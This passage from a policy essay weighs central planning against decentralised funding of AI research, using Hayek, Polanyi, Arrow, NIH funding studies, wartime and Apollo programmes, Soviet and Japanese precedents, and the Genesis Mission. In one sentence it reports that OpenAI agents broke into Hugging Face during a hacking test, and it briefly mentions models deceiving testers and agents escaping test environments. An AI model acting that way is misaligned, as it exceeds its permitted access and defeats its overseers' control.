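An untested research idea has no such price. In Polanyi's account, published results take the place of prices, but they are a much poorer signal. A buyer of tin needs one number, whereas a scientist has to find a paper, understand it and judge whether it is right. Scientists also publish successes more readily than failures. AI companies keep many of their methods secret, which makes them more like Polanyi's helpers with separate copies of the puzzle than his helpers around one table. When one company abandons an idea after an expensive failure, a competitor may pay for the same failure again.

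Hayek also concedes that a panel of well-chosen experts may be best placed to command scientific knowledge, although someone has to choose them. His argument is mainly about practical knowledge of a particular time and place. In an AI laboratory, this would include knowing that a training run has started to go wrong, that some chips will be free next week or that a colleague has an idea that nearly works. A ministry whose advisers had mastered the scientific literature could still lack this knowledge.

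Prices also leave out externalities such as the risk of a disaster, so the price system Hayek described would direct AI chips to a reckless experiment if it were profitable.

### Known goals, large companies and bans

The case against planning is weaker when the goal is clear and only engineering problems remain. An authority that wants a larger data centre can list the parts, order them and check that they work. It is much harder to plan the search for a reliable way to tell whether an AI system is deceiving its testers, because nobody knows which line of research will produce one.

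Even then, an authority can back several approaches at once. If five independent approaches each have a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67%, whether one ministry or five companies pay for them. But a single committee is likely to choose approaches that share its own assumptions, and if a shared assumption is wrong, all five fail together. With that shared risk, the chance that at least one succeeds could be little better than 20%.

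Polanyi expressly excluded industrial and government laboratories from his argument, and most frontier AI research now takes place in industry. Managers at frontier developers already plan research on a vast scale when they divide chips among teams. Hayek called planning by organised industries a "halfway house" between central planning and competition, and said few people like it when they see it.

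The practical choice in AI is between several planners and one. With several, a researcher whose managers reject an idea can take it to a competitor, and people who change jobs carry knowledge with them. A company that plans badly loses customers to one that plans better. Under a single national project, a researcher whose idea was rejected would have nowhere else in the country to take it, and the managers might not discover their mistake for years.

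Polanyi's argument is weakest against a ban. "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it," he wrote, citing the Soviet Union's 25-year halt to research in genetics. A regulator can forbid training runs above a certain size without knowing what discoveries they would have produced. But the regulator must still judge whether the danger justifies the loss, and the relativity story suggests that nobody can list what would be lost.

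A central authority needs to know much more to stop dangerous research while letting safety research continue, because it has to sort the projects and the same experiment may serve both purposes. For example, a study of how models deceive their testers could help a developer prevent deception or make it harder to detect.

If the government fixed the total amount of compute and let companies trade allowances, officials would not have to rank experiments. The price would rise, as with tin in Hayek's example, and each company would drop the experiments it valued least. But those could easily be the safety experiments, if most of their benefit goes to other people.

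### Research that nobody can sell

The planners' best reply to Hayek and Polanyi is that markets can use existing knowledge well and still pay for too little new knowledge.

The American economist Kenneth Arrow set out the theory in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). He starts with the risk that research will fail, as it often does. Nobody can fully insure against failure, because a researcher who is paid for failing has less reason to succeed. A large company can spread the risk over many small projects, but Arrow considers this an imperfect solution.

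Information is also hard to sell. Buyers cannot judge what an idea is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it for nothing. The first buyer can also copy it cheaply and compete with the seller. Patents help, but any substantial charge for an idea excludes people who could have used it at almost no cost to anyone. For all these reasons, Arrow expects a free market to underinvest in research, and most of all in basic research, which aims more at understanding than at a product.

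Richard Nelson had made a related argument in a 1959 article. Basic research is most useful when everyone can build on the results, but a company has most reason to pay for it when it can keep the results to itself. *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Research"*, a later look back at the article, finds that much of it has stood up well. The main exception is that inventors have patented some basic results, which has caused problems.

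Knowledge Problem's *Should the Government Fund Scientific Research?* objects to the usual case for subsidies on the grounds that free riders do not matter if the inventor's own gain covers the cost. To apply this to AI safety, suppose a new method of testing models costs $10 million and spares the public $100 million in expected harm. If the developer captures 5% of the benefit, it gains $5 million and drops the project. If it captures 15%, it gains $15 million and goes ahead, even though other people receive most of the benefit for free.

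The objection is correct, but it shows only that the shortfall in safety research varies by topic. Companies have good commercial reasons to stop their agents from deleting customers' files. They have much less reason to develop ways of checking a competitor's model, or to study what happens when thousands of agents from different companies interact. Arrow's theory suggests that public money would do the most good where commercial incentives are weak, but it doesn't show how large the shortfall is. For research and development as a whole, the National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) reviewed serious theoretical objections to subsidies and still upheld the presumption that, without government support, society spends too little on new scientific and technological knowledge.

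Paying for research is different from directing it. Arrow sees a "strong case for centralized decision making" where information is costly to pass on and buyers cannot judge it in advance. But he warns that a contractor has less reason to be efficient when the government covers its costs, however high they are. Polanyi would let the government pay and leave the choice of projects to scientists.

Polanyi's rule that money should follow distinguished scientists works badly for a neglected field, which may need the money before it can attract them. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, deliberately tries to do what the Royal Society failed to do. Its staff write calls for proposals to fill "portfolio gaps", areas in which the agency has no active grants. Public research on practical problems has greatly benefited American agriculture,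 according to Issues in Science and Technology's *A Science Funding Contrarian*, and modern drug development depends on it too. Polanyi was too pessimistic about whether officials could shape science, since in such cases they did so by choosing the problem and leaving the discoveries to researchers.

### The price of changing direction

In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, studied 453 NIH calls from 2006 to 2009 to find out how much money it takes to make a scientist work on something different. Each call set aside roughly $2–3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children.

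Myers measured the distance between each call and each scientist's earlier publications with a program that compares the topics in two texts. The program gives a higher similarity score when both texts often mention the same rare topics. Other things being equal, a shared topic that appears in one paper in a thousand counts ten times as much as one that appears in one paper in a hundred. He then looked at who applied. If scientists pass over a well-funded call on a distant topic and apply to a smaller one closer to their own work, their choices show how much money would make up for the distance. He also allowed for the number of competitors each applicant could expect.

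Distance mattered far more than money. A chart reproduced in the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) shows that being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Moving a scientist by one standard deviation took a fourfold increase in expected funding, or an extra $1 million a year according to Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), which reprints the abstract of an earlier version of the study.

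One standard deviation is a small change. Myers's appendix gives the example of a team that has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A close next project would be a dengue vaccine in monkeys, and one standard deviation further away is a vaccine against the monkey version of HIV. According to Myers (2019), in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, scientists would expect about $4 million to change their work by 30%, which is more than any of the NIH's common grants provides.

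Myers also tested whether the money changed what scientists did by comparing applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the aims of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years, so a government that wants a lasting change of direction has to keep funding the work.

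Still, Myers found that the calls attracted more productive scientists, which may more than offset the extra cost of steering. The earlier version of the paper had judged the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research to be about equal. So the NIH's experience supports Polanyi's view that scientists are hard to redirect, but not his view that trying is pointless.

AI researchers may cost less to redirect than biologists. A biologist who changes subject may need new equipment, and single pieces often cost more than $100,000, whereas the same chips can run a safety experiment one day and train a commercial model the next. An AI research agent changes topic as soon as someone changes its instructions. People could cost more, though, because a public funder has to compete with what frontier developers pay. Myers's figures come from academics in one field, so they are not a sound basis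 for setting an AI budget.

Governments can also influence research without choosing topics. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked academics how hypothetical grants of randomly varied size and length would change their plans. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but had no such effect on researchers without secure jobs. Longer and larger grants both made researchers care less about speed, which suggests that much of the racing in science is for money. If AI safety researchers respond the same way, stable funding would encourage them to work more patiently, even if officials didn't choose their projects.

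Leaving the choice to scientists is not ideal either. Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025) used a national survey to infer how productive researchers believe they are from what they would give up for more money and time. They estimate that dividing the existing budget better could be worth billions of dollars. In another version of the study, Bertolotti and colleagues estimate that it would raise output as much as a 40% larger budget divided the way funders divide it now. But they also found the gaps between actual and ideal funding difficult to predict. A planner who knew where the gaps were could do much better than the present system, but it is not clear how a planner would find them.

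### Frey's case for many explorers

In *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2025) applies Hayek's argument to AI. He argues that central planners do well while a technology is predictable and badly when nobody knows which approach will work. They can improve a known product or catch up with a leader, but breakthroughs, in his view, need many independent teams trying different things.

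Frey thinks AI still needs such breakthroughs and that they will not come from larger models alone. Between 2019 and 2024, he writes, language models grew 10,000-fold but still scored only about 5% on ARC, a test of reasoning with visual puzzles, while a leaner method passed 20%. These figures were out of date when he published them, because OpenAI's o3, a language model trained to reason at length, had scored about 76% on the original ARC test in December 2024. That result weakens his claim that language models had stalled, but it fits his broader argument, because o3 depended on a new training method as well as on scale.

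He is as worried about large companies as about governments. He objects to employment contracts that stop staff from joining competitors, to technology giants buying stakes in promising start-ups, and to licensing rules that keep newcomers out. This is a fair answer to the claim that AI is already centrally planned, because if a few companies restrict exploration, merging them into one state project would restrict it further.

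Frey's argument is less helpful on the dangers of AI. He judges institutions by how much innovation and productivity they produce, and a system that is good at finding useful methods will also find harmful ones faster. Someone who wants AI to slow down could accept everything he says about central control and welcome the resulting stagnation. But safety research would probably stagnate too, and a single authority that backed the wrong approach to safety would have no competitor to expose the error.

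More competition would not lead companies to fund research that nobody can sell. A government could fund several safety teams to fill that gap, and letting each team choose its own methods would keep the benefits of independent exploration. Myers's results suggest that the money would achieve the most if it went to people who already work on closely related problems.

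## What happened when governments directed research in the past?

The NIH funding calls that Myers studied offered a few million dollars each, and scientists could ignore them. Governments have also directed research on a far larger scale. In the debate over AI, supporters of central direction cite the atomic bomb and the Moon landings, while opponents cite Soviet genetics and Japan's attempt in the 1980s to build intelligent computers.

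### The bomb and the wartime laboratories

The Manhattan Project had one aim, to build an atomic bomb before Germany did. President Roosevelt gave it tentative approval in January 1942 and final approval that December. The Army Corps of Engineers ran it under General Leslie Groves, and a laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the weapon. The United States tested a bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan in August.

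The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion, or about $22 billion in 2008 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). That was about fifteen times the original estimate. Hardly anyone in Congress knew what the money was for. Groves later wrote that the Secretary of War discouraged members from asking questions, and in February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department effectively unlimited funding.

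Nobody in the Manhattan Project knew which bomb fuel would be easier to produce, so the Army built plants to enrich uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and plants to make plutonium at Hanford, Washington. Researchers expected to use either fuel in a bomb that fires one piece into another, but in 1944 they discovered that plutonium from a reactor would go off too early in that design. Los Alamos reorganised that summer around a bomb that uses explosives to squeeze the plutonium, while work on the uranium bomb continued. A central authority can therefore pursue rival approaches if it is willing to pay for some that it may never use.

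The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) directed research more loosely, setting goals for work that other people carried out. Vannevar Bush, an engineer and head of a scientific foundation, persuaded Roosevelt to set up its forerunner in June 1940. Bush left most researchers with their employers and signed contracts with companies and universities. OSRD's more than 2,200 contracts were worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars (Gross and Sampat, 2023, *America, Jump-Started*). That is roughly a third of the cost of the Manhattan Project, adjusted for inflation. OSRD helped to pay for radar, mass-produced penicillin, malaria treatments and the early work on nuclear fission.

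Gross and Sampat tested whether OSRD's influence lasted by counting patents from 1930 to 1970 in each county and technology. They compared pairs of county and technology in which OSRD had funded many of the 1940s patents with pairs in which it had funded none. The two groups followed the same trend before the war, but by 1970 the most heavily funded pairs were producing 40–50% more patents a year than the unfunded ones. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, the centre of wartime radar research, inventors took out ten times as many electronics patents in 1960 as before the war.

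The growth came mostly from outside the wartime contractors, as new firms started up or moved in and inventors learned from their neighbours. Later federal money helped but was not essential. American invention also made a lasting shift towards electronics and communications. The NIH calls had no comparable effect, so OSRD is much stronger evidence that a government can permanently change the direction of research.

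OSRD chose strong laboratories in promising fields, so the study cannot rule out that some of those places were about to grow quickly anyway, even though trends before the war matched. It also relies on patents, which are a poor measure of how useful an invention is. The benefits were concentrated, too. Senator Harley Kilgore complained during the war that the money went to big companies and a handful of universities, and that many of the companies kept the patents.

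### Apollo

In 1961, after the Soviet Union put the first human into space, President Kennedy set the goal of landing a man on the Moon by the end of the decade, and Congress agreed to fund the Apollo programme. NASA, the civilian space agency, managed the work, and contractors built most of the equipment. Apollo 11 landed in July 1969, and five more crews landed by December 1972.

Estimates of the cost depend on what one counts. The Congressional Research Service gives NASA's figure of $19.4 billion, about $98 billion in 2008 dollars. Dreier, in *A new accounting for Apollo*, adds buildings, operations and the tracking network and reaches $25.8 billion before inflation. At its peak, Apollo took 2.2% of federal spending, more than twice the Manhattan Project's highest share. Much of the money came early, when engineers still had the hardest problems to solve. Few NASA programmes since have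 been so lucky, and most have missed their original schedules, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*

NASA also changed its plan when an engineer argued against it. In 1961 most of its managers wanted to land one large spacecraft on the Moon, either flying it there directly or assembling it in Earth orbit first. John Houbolt, who worked at one of NASA's research centres, bypassed his superiors to argue for leaving the main ship in orbit around the Moon and sending down a small lander. NASA adopted this plan in 1962.

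Apollo achieved its goal, but it helped the economy much less than its admirers often assume. Its economic effect is hard to measure because NASA hired companies that were already good at such work and might have grown anyway. *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2025) addresses this problem by using declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology to identify the American counties and industries that had patented similar technology before the Soviet Union launched its first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957. These places had an early advantage in space work for reasons unrelated to NASA's choice of contractors.

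Kantor says in *Technological spillovers* (American Economic Association, 2025) that the favoured industries grew by 35–50% relative to others. But other industries in the same counties did not benefit, nor did neighbouring counties, and the favoured firms became larger but not clearly more productive. Each dollar of spending raised local output by about 30 cents. Florida State University (2026), where Kantor works, compares this with 60–80 cents for government spending in general. The data run to 1992, so even fairly slow benefits should have appeared.

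Kantor and Whalley's estimate has changed a good deal between versions. Gross and Sampat cite a 2022 version as evidence of a large effect per dollar. Kantor and Whalley described the economic effects as "meaningful" in a 2023 working paper, but as "modest" in the published version. The published result deserves more weight than the drafts, but relying on the exact figure would be unwise.

Kantor's explanation is that Apollo's engineers combined existing ideas sooner than others would have, but added little new knowledge. Wartime electronics and penicillin also already had civilian buyers, whereas NASA was the only customer for a Moon rocket. Whalley thinks people should judge a programme like Apollo by how much they value its mission. By that standard, the case for a state AI programme would depend on the value of the AI it was meant to build, not on spin-offs.

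### A ban and an unbuilt network

The Soviet Union's treatment of genetics is the standard warning against political control of science. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist, promised the government that harvests would improve rapidly. He taught that plants pass on traits they acquire during their lives, and he denied that genes exist. The authorities arrested his most distinguished opponent, the plant geneticist Nikolai Vavilov, in 1940, and he died in prison in 1943. In August 1948, Lysenko announced to the Soviet academy of agricultural sciences that the Communist Party's leaders had approved his views. The authorities then closed genetics laboratories, dismissed their staff and removed the subject from the curriculum. Lysenko kept his influence until Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader who had protected him, fell from power in October 1964.

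Soviet biology lost a generation of researchers, and farmers adopted methods that did not work, though nobody can reliably estimate the total harm. Research continued in other countries, and Crick and Watson published the structure of DNA in 1953, while the Soviet ban on genetics was in force.

The Lysenko case is a poor match for most proposals about AI, because Soviet officials not only chose problems for scientists but also ruled on which theory was true. It better shows what happens when critics cannot speak. Field trials could have exposed Lysenko's errors, but biologists who reported bad results risked prison.

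In the Soviet Union, a subject was safer if the military needed it. The government banned genetics, but it also developed an atomic bomb, which it tested in 1949. Computer scientists had somewhat more freedom than geneticists, though they had to choose their words carefully. *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* reports that they said "storage" instead of "computer memory", and that the term "logical operations" was risky because it might suggest that machines could think.

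By the 1960s computers were respectable, and the Soviet computer scientist Viktor Glushkov wanted to use them to run the economy. His All-State Automated System, or OGAS, would have connected Moscow to tens of thousands of computer centres in factories, according to *The Soviet Internet*. Planners would have received information in real time and used computer models to balance supply and demand. In effect, Glushkov proposed a technical answer to Hayek's objection to planning. He estimated that the network would cost about 20 billion roubles over 15 years.

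The Soviet leadership never tried Glushkov's idea. In 1965 it preferred a reform by the economist Yevsei Liberman, who said his plan would cost only the paper it was written on, according to e-flux's *The Great Accelerator*. News of ARPANET, the American military's forerunner of the internet, revived interest in Glushkov's idea. On 1 October 1970 he went to the Kremlin to ask the Politburo, the Party's ruling committee, for money (CIRSD, *The Soviet InterNyet*). The finance ministry opposed him and the Politburo refused. A year later the Politburo endorsed only local systems, according to the P2P Foundation's *OGAS*.

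The historian Benjamin Peters argues in *How not to network a nation* that the Americans succeeded through well-managed state subsidies and cooperation, while the Soviet project stumbled because self-interested institutions competed without restraint. A Furtherfield review calls this thesis "specious" and criticizes the book for saying too little about how the work ran day to day.

Whoever is right, OGAS is weak evidence against central direction, because no central authority ever committed itself to the project. It is better evidence that parts of a government can have conflicting plans, and that a ministry can block a national programme if it stands to lose power. A ministry of AI would have to deal with departments of defence, commerce and energy that all had their own plans.

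### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

The closest precedent for government-directed AI research is Japan's Fifth Generation Computer System project, led by the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI). MITI had spent years helping Japanese companies catch up with foreign computer makers. By 1979 they largely had, and MITI wanted Japan to lead. A committee held well over a hundred meetings before choosing an approach, according to the computer scientist Koichi Furukawa, whose account appears in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993). In Frey's terms, the ministry was moving from catching up, which planners do well, to leading, which they do badly.

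The committee chose logic programming, in which a person writes facts and rules rather than instructions to carry out, and the computer works out what follows. Given the facts that Anna is Ben's mother and Ben is Carla's father, and a rule defining grandmothers, the computer can conclude that Anna is Carla's grandmother. Each application of a rule is one inference. MITI hoped that a machine with enough rules, and enough processors applying them at once, could understand language and give expert advice.

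In 1982 MITI and private companies founded a research institute, ICOT. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the investment at 54.15 billion yen, or $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers. Adjusted for inflation, this is less than a hundredth of the cost of Apollo. The project had three stages and took eleven years instead of the planned ten.

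| Goal in 1981 | Result in 1992 |
|---|---|
| A prototype with 1,000 processors | About 1,000 processors in total, spread over five machines |
| Between 100 million and 1 billion inferences a second | About 200 million, if all the processors could have worked together without loss |
| Hardware and software based on logic | A new programming language, KL1, and a complete operating system, PIMOS |
| Machines for practical "knowledge information processing" | Demonstrations in law, genetics, chip design and other fields, with little real use |
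| Original research for the whole world | Published results and free software, which ran properly only on the project's own machines |

The processor count comes from the project's own *Achievements of the FGCS Project*. The speed is calculated from Furukawa's figures, which imply about 200,000 inferences a second per processor.

So the project came close to its measurable targets but missed its larger purpose. The AI pioneer John McCarthy had complained early on, in *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), that the stated aim was "a vague term". Ten years later, in *Some Thoughts on the FGCS Project*, Stevens thought people were still confused about whether the project was basic research or advanced development.

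ICOT asked foreign computer scientists to judge the results in 1992. In *Report on FGCS Project*, Gallaire considered the scientific success beyond dispute but found very little of the "actual use" he had expected by then. Even the Japanese manufacturers that had lent staff to the project did not seem to be adopting its technology. In *Report*, Shapiro (1992) thought the applications showed that logic programming was practical, but not that it was better than the alternatives. He blamed this on the artificial setting and argued that the people who need an application should develop it.

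Other reviewers were much kinder. Clark (1992), in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, believed that no other computer science research project had had as much impact, though he asked whether ICOT needed to build five machines. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, called it an outstanding success, but he had known the project's leaders since 1979 and shared their belief in logic. At the evaluation workshop, one logic programmer after another praised the project and asked for more time. Shapiro described this as "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the two MITI officials present, though he acknowledged that the speakers might still be right. The written reports contain real criticism, but it came from people who broadly wanted the research to continue.

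Japan's Fifth Generation project was arguably not a plain failure. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996) point out in *Japan's technology policy* that critics attack it for producing no commercial results, although MITI had intended it as basic research for the international community and never as a way to make Japanese industry more competitive. Garvey similarly argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Japan's Fifth Generation* that American experts presented an open, international project as an economic threat, and that governments across the developed world responded by funding their own AI programmes. Treleaven writes in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* that its main effect in Europe was to change how governments organised such research, in a region where companies and universities had hardly spoken to each other.

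This defence answers the charge that Japan wasted its money, but it is weaker against the charge that the government chose the wrong route to AI. Today's AI systems are neural networks that learn from examples, and they owe very little to logic programming. MITI's committee did not choose neural networks, although an early ancestor of the ones that now recognise images came from Japan. Kunihiko Fukushima published it in 1980 while working in the laboratories of the national broadcaster, NHK.

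In fairness, hardly anyone in 1981 would have. American investors backed companies that sold special computers for Lisp, another language for AI based on symbols and rules, and that market collapsed in 1987. But those investors didn't have to persuade a national committee before trying something else.

ICOT did learn from some of its mistakes. It planned each stage in detail only at the end of the previous one, according to *R&D History of the FGCS Project*. When Prolog, its original logic language, proved unsuitable for many processors working at once, the researchers designed a replacement. But all this stayed within logic programming, and no rival team inside the project had a reason to question the choice of logic. Gallaire approved of this and advised any new research centre to stick to one type of technology, because doing so lets researchers study a problem from several related angles.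 That advice is good for one laboratory among many, but riskier for a country's only large programme.

### What the successes had in common

The table compares the six cases on five points. Several of the entries are matters of judgement.

| Programme | Clear goal? | Settled science? | Rival approaches inside? | Could bad news get through? | Deadline or customer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Yes | Fission yes, bomb design no | Yes | Yes, inside the project | The war and the armed forces |
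| OSRD | Yes, problem by problem | It varied | Yes, among many contractors | Yes, from military users | The war and the armed forces |
| Apollo | Yes | Mostly | Yes, until 1962 | Sometimes | The end of the decade; NASA |
| Lysenko's biology | Only in general terms | His theory was false | No | No | No customer who could refuse |
| OGAS | Broad | Partly | Rival institutions blocked it | Unclear | No powerful customer wanted it |
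| Fifth Generation | For hardware only | No | No, logic only | Partly | Ten years, but few real users |

Criticism sometimes reached NASA's leaders during Apollo. Houbolt's letters got through. But when Congress questioned NASA's head after three astronauts died in a fire during a ground test in January 1967, he seemed not to know that his own Apollo director had criticised the capsule's manufacturer in 1965.

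The Congressional Research Service reached a similar view of goals and customers by comparing the atomic bomb and Moon landing programmes with federal research on energy technology. The US government spent $118 billion (in 2008 dollars) on energy technology research between 1974 and 2008, more than either of the other programmes cost. But the government wanted energy supplies to be varied, cheap and clean at the same time, and private buyers would decide whether the products succeeded. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which supported projects that industry considered too uncertain, closed in 1986, after oil prices had fallen.

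In 2026, research on AI capabilities meets these conditions better than research on AI safety does. Developers already know how to make models more capable, and they can measure much of the improvement. A government could plan a larger version of this work much as NASA planned rockets. Money would not be the obstacle, since American technology companies already spend more on data centres in a year than the whole Apollo programme cost, adjusted for inflation.

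Safety is harder to plan for. Everyone at the test site could see that the bomb had worked, but nobody has an equally convincing test that an AI system will do what its developer intends. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during what should have been a routine test of hacking skill. A programme told to "make AI safe" would start with a vague goal and unsettled science, as the Fifth Generation project did. It could do better by funding narrower results that somebody needs, such as a way to stop agents from escaping a test environment.

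Rival approaches survive today because several companies compete, although all build on neural networks. A single national project would have to preserve those differences deliberately, as Groves did with his two fuels. It would also have to decide which failures its researchers could report. In 2026 AI workers can sign open letters, or resign and criticise their employers in public, but companies still keep many technical failures secret. Official secrecy could prevent that public criticism without leading researchers to share more of their technical failures.

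Unlike a capable model, which has many customers, safety research often has none unless a government or an insurer pays for it. The deadlines under the White House accord put more pressure on procedures than on scientific results.

### Why these cases prove less than people claim

People remember the Manhattan Project and Apollo because they succeeded spectacularly, and Lysenko because he did so much damage. Most government research programmes have results somewhere in between and get left out of the debate, so nobody can judge from the famous ones how often central direction works.

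Other governments attempted the same goals and failed. Germany started state-backed work on nuclear fission in 1939 but never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. The Soviet Union approved its own plan for a crewed Moon landing in 1964, with much the same science as the Americans and the same race to win. Its design bureaus fought over money and engines, and its Moon rocket failed on all four launches between 1969 and 1972. A clear goal and a deadline were evidently not enough, and rivalry inside a programme can also be destructive.

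We also cannot tell from six cases which conditions matter most, because five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and the three successes all came from one rich country during a war or a contest with the Soviet Union. Hindsight also affects how we judge whether each condition was met. The science behind the atomic bomb looks settled now, but in 1942 the project's managers were unsure enough to build two sets of fuel plants.

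People who want to slow AI down can learn even less from this history, because nearly all of these programmes were meant to speed research up. Arms-control treaties and research moratoria are closer precedents. The ban on genetics shows only that a state willing to imprison scientists can stop a field at home while other countries carry on.

Two episodes bear on whether a state programme would slow down when it should. After the Apollo 1 fire in 1967, NASA flew no astronauts for about twenty months while engineers redesigned the capsule, and it still met Kennedy's deadline. By late 1944 Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, which removed the original reason for the Manhattan Project. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, but almost everyone else stayed and the work continued at full speed.

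## How do governments set the goals of AI research today?

Most governments steer AI research indirectly. The officials who run the Genesis Mission, for example, mostly write calls for proposals and wait for applications, and researchers who dislike the topics can work on something else. President Trump compared the mission to the Manhattan Project in the order that launched it, but Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, could tell a laboratory to drop one bomb design and start on another.

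### Ways to steer research without owning it

| Tool | What the state chooses | What it leaves to researchers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | The topic and the winning proposals | The methods and often the exact question | British grants for AI safety |
| Prizes | The result that earns the money | Whether to compete, and how | An American contest in repairing software |
| Public computing | Who gets time on the machines | The experiments | European supercomputers |
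| Procurement | The product it wants to buy | The design, and what else to sell | Chinese police contracts |
| Investment funds | The industry, and sometimes the companies | Daily research decisions | China's national AI fund |
| Restrictions on topics | What researchers should leave alone | Everything else | An American request to pause code-breaking research |

Prizes require the least foresight from officials. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a contest from 2023 to 2025 for AI systems that find and fix security flaws without human help. In the final, the systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. The winning team received $4 million. DARPA could judge whether a program had been repaired without knowing in advance which method would work. A prize for an AI system that never deceives its users would be much harder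 to award, because judges have no reliable test for deception.

### The Genesis Mission

Trump signed the executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025) on 24 November 2025. In it, he describes America as being in "a race for global technology dominance". The order covers six fields, including biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump executive order launches AI Genesis Mission*. It also provides for a shared platform of supercomputers and scientific data. The Department of Energy (2025) announced the goal of doubling the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, which would take growth of about 7% a year.

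The Department of Energy, which leads the Genesis Mission, awarded the first $320 million in December 2025, largely to national laboratories (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*, 2025). In February 2026 it published a list of 26 challenges (Zhang, *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission*, 2026). It then invited proposals and received a record response, which Darío Gil, the under secretary who runs the mission, said was two and a half times the size of the department's next largest (Axios, *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*, 2026).

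In July the US Department of Energy selected 278 projects involving 342 institutions, with $60 million for the use of AI in nuclear energy (*US DOE Unveils 278 AI-Driven Science Projects Under Genesis Mission*, 2026). In October it announced twelve larger awards worth $159 million in total, or about $13 million each (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). One team will build a computer model of an experimental fusion device to improve how the device runs. Another will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold so that AI models can learn from it.

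The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, thinks the Genesis Mission has too many goals. "The Manhattan Project had one goal, not 26," it writes in *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*. The department's call for proposals listed 21 priority areas that only partly matched the 26 challenges. Some of the goals are precise, such as building nuclear reactors twice as fast and cutting their operating costs by more than half. Narrowing the list would take money from some national laboratories, and members of Congress from those laboratories' states would probably object.

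Much of the money is not new. IFP found that most of the early funding came out of the department's regular budget. The House signalled that it would refuse a further $1.2 billion for a new office to support the mission. In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, promised $5 billion for AI in science, to come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies. He also said that total federal research funding would fall in 2027, according to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026). In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Gil disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis. But if total funding falls while spending on AI grows, funding for other research must fall.

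The administration has also proposed letting political appointees, rather than scientific reviewers, decide which applications win federal grants. The plan drew nearly 500,000 public comments, according to *How Trump’s “America First” Administration Could Shut U.S. Scientists Out* (Song, 2026). Kratsios defends the change by saying that fewer applicants now propose groundbreaking ideas. Under the change, public funding would no longer meet Polanyi's condition that scientists decide where the money goes.

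A year in, the department can count projects and institutions, but those numbers don't show whether science has become more productive. Gil has set some targets that people can check later, including quantum computers that are no longer prone to errors by 2028 and commercially viable fusion plants in the 2030s, according to Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026).

The Genesis mission gives scientists a reason to use AI, but it has little influence over what frontier AI developers build. At least 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, have signed agreements with the department to contribute computing power or expertise in return for access to its data and equipment. But private companies have invested over $100 billion in new data centres, far more than the mission can spend.

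### China's plans and funds

China's government has set national targets for AI since 2017, when the State Council, its cabinet, published a development plan. Under the plan, China was to match the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The core AI industry was to grow to 400 billion yuan by 2025 and 1 trillion yuan, about $140 billion, by 2030. By official estimates, the industry passed the 2025 target early. This is weak evidence that the plan worked, because AI grew quickly elsewhere too and officials decide which companies count.

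A newer policy, AI Plus, focuses more on using AI than on inventing it. In August 2025 the State Council called for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

The government supports these plans with investment funds. In a typical guidance fund, the state supplies part of the capital, other investors supply the rest, and managers choose companies within a favoured industry. A national fund for AI started in early 2025 with about 60 billion yuan, and one for semiconductors had raised 344 billion yuan the year before. Yet DeepSeek, the Chinese developer that most surprised its American competitors in early 2025, got its money from a hedge fund, and it is not clear that the state funds would have chosen to back it.

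The best evidence on whether Chinese policy changed AI research comes from police contracts. A company that sells facial-recognition software to the police may also get access to surveillance video, which it could not collect itself. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) tested whether this data helped companies develop products for other customers. The study gathered information on facial-recognition companies and their public security contracts, and used each agency's capacity to collect video to estimate how much data its contract offered.

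Any government contract brings money and prestige, so a firm might produce more software after winning one even if it received no data. The three economists therefore compared contracts that came with a lot of data with contracts that came with little. Suppose firms release five extra products after a contract with a lot of data and three after a contract with little. The data would then explain at most two of the five. Their method, called triple differences, adds a further comparison to remove other differences between the groups.

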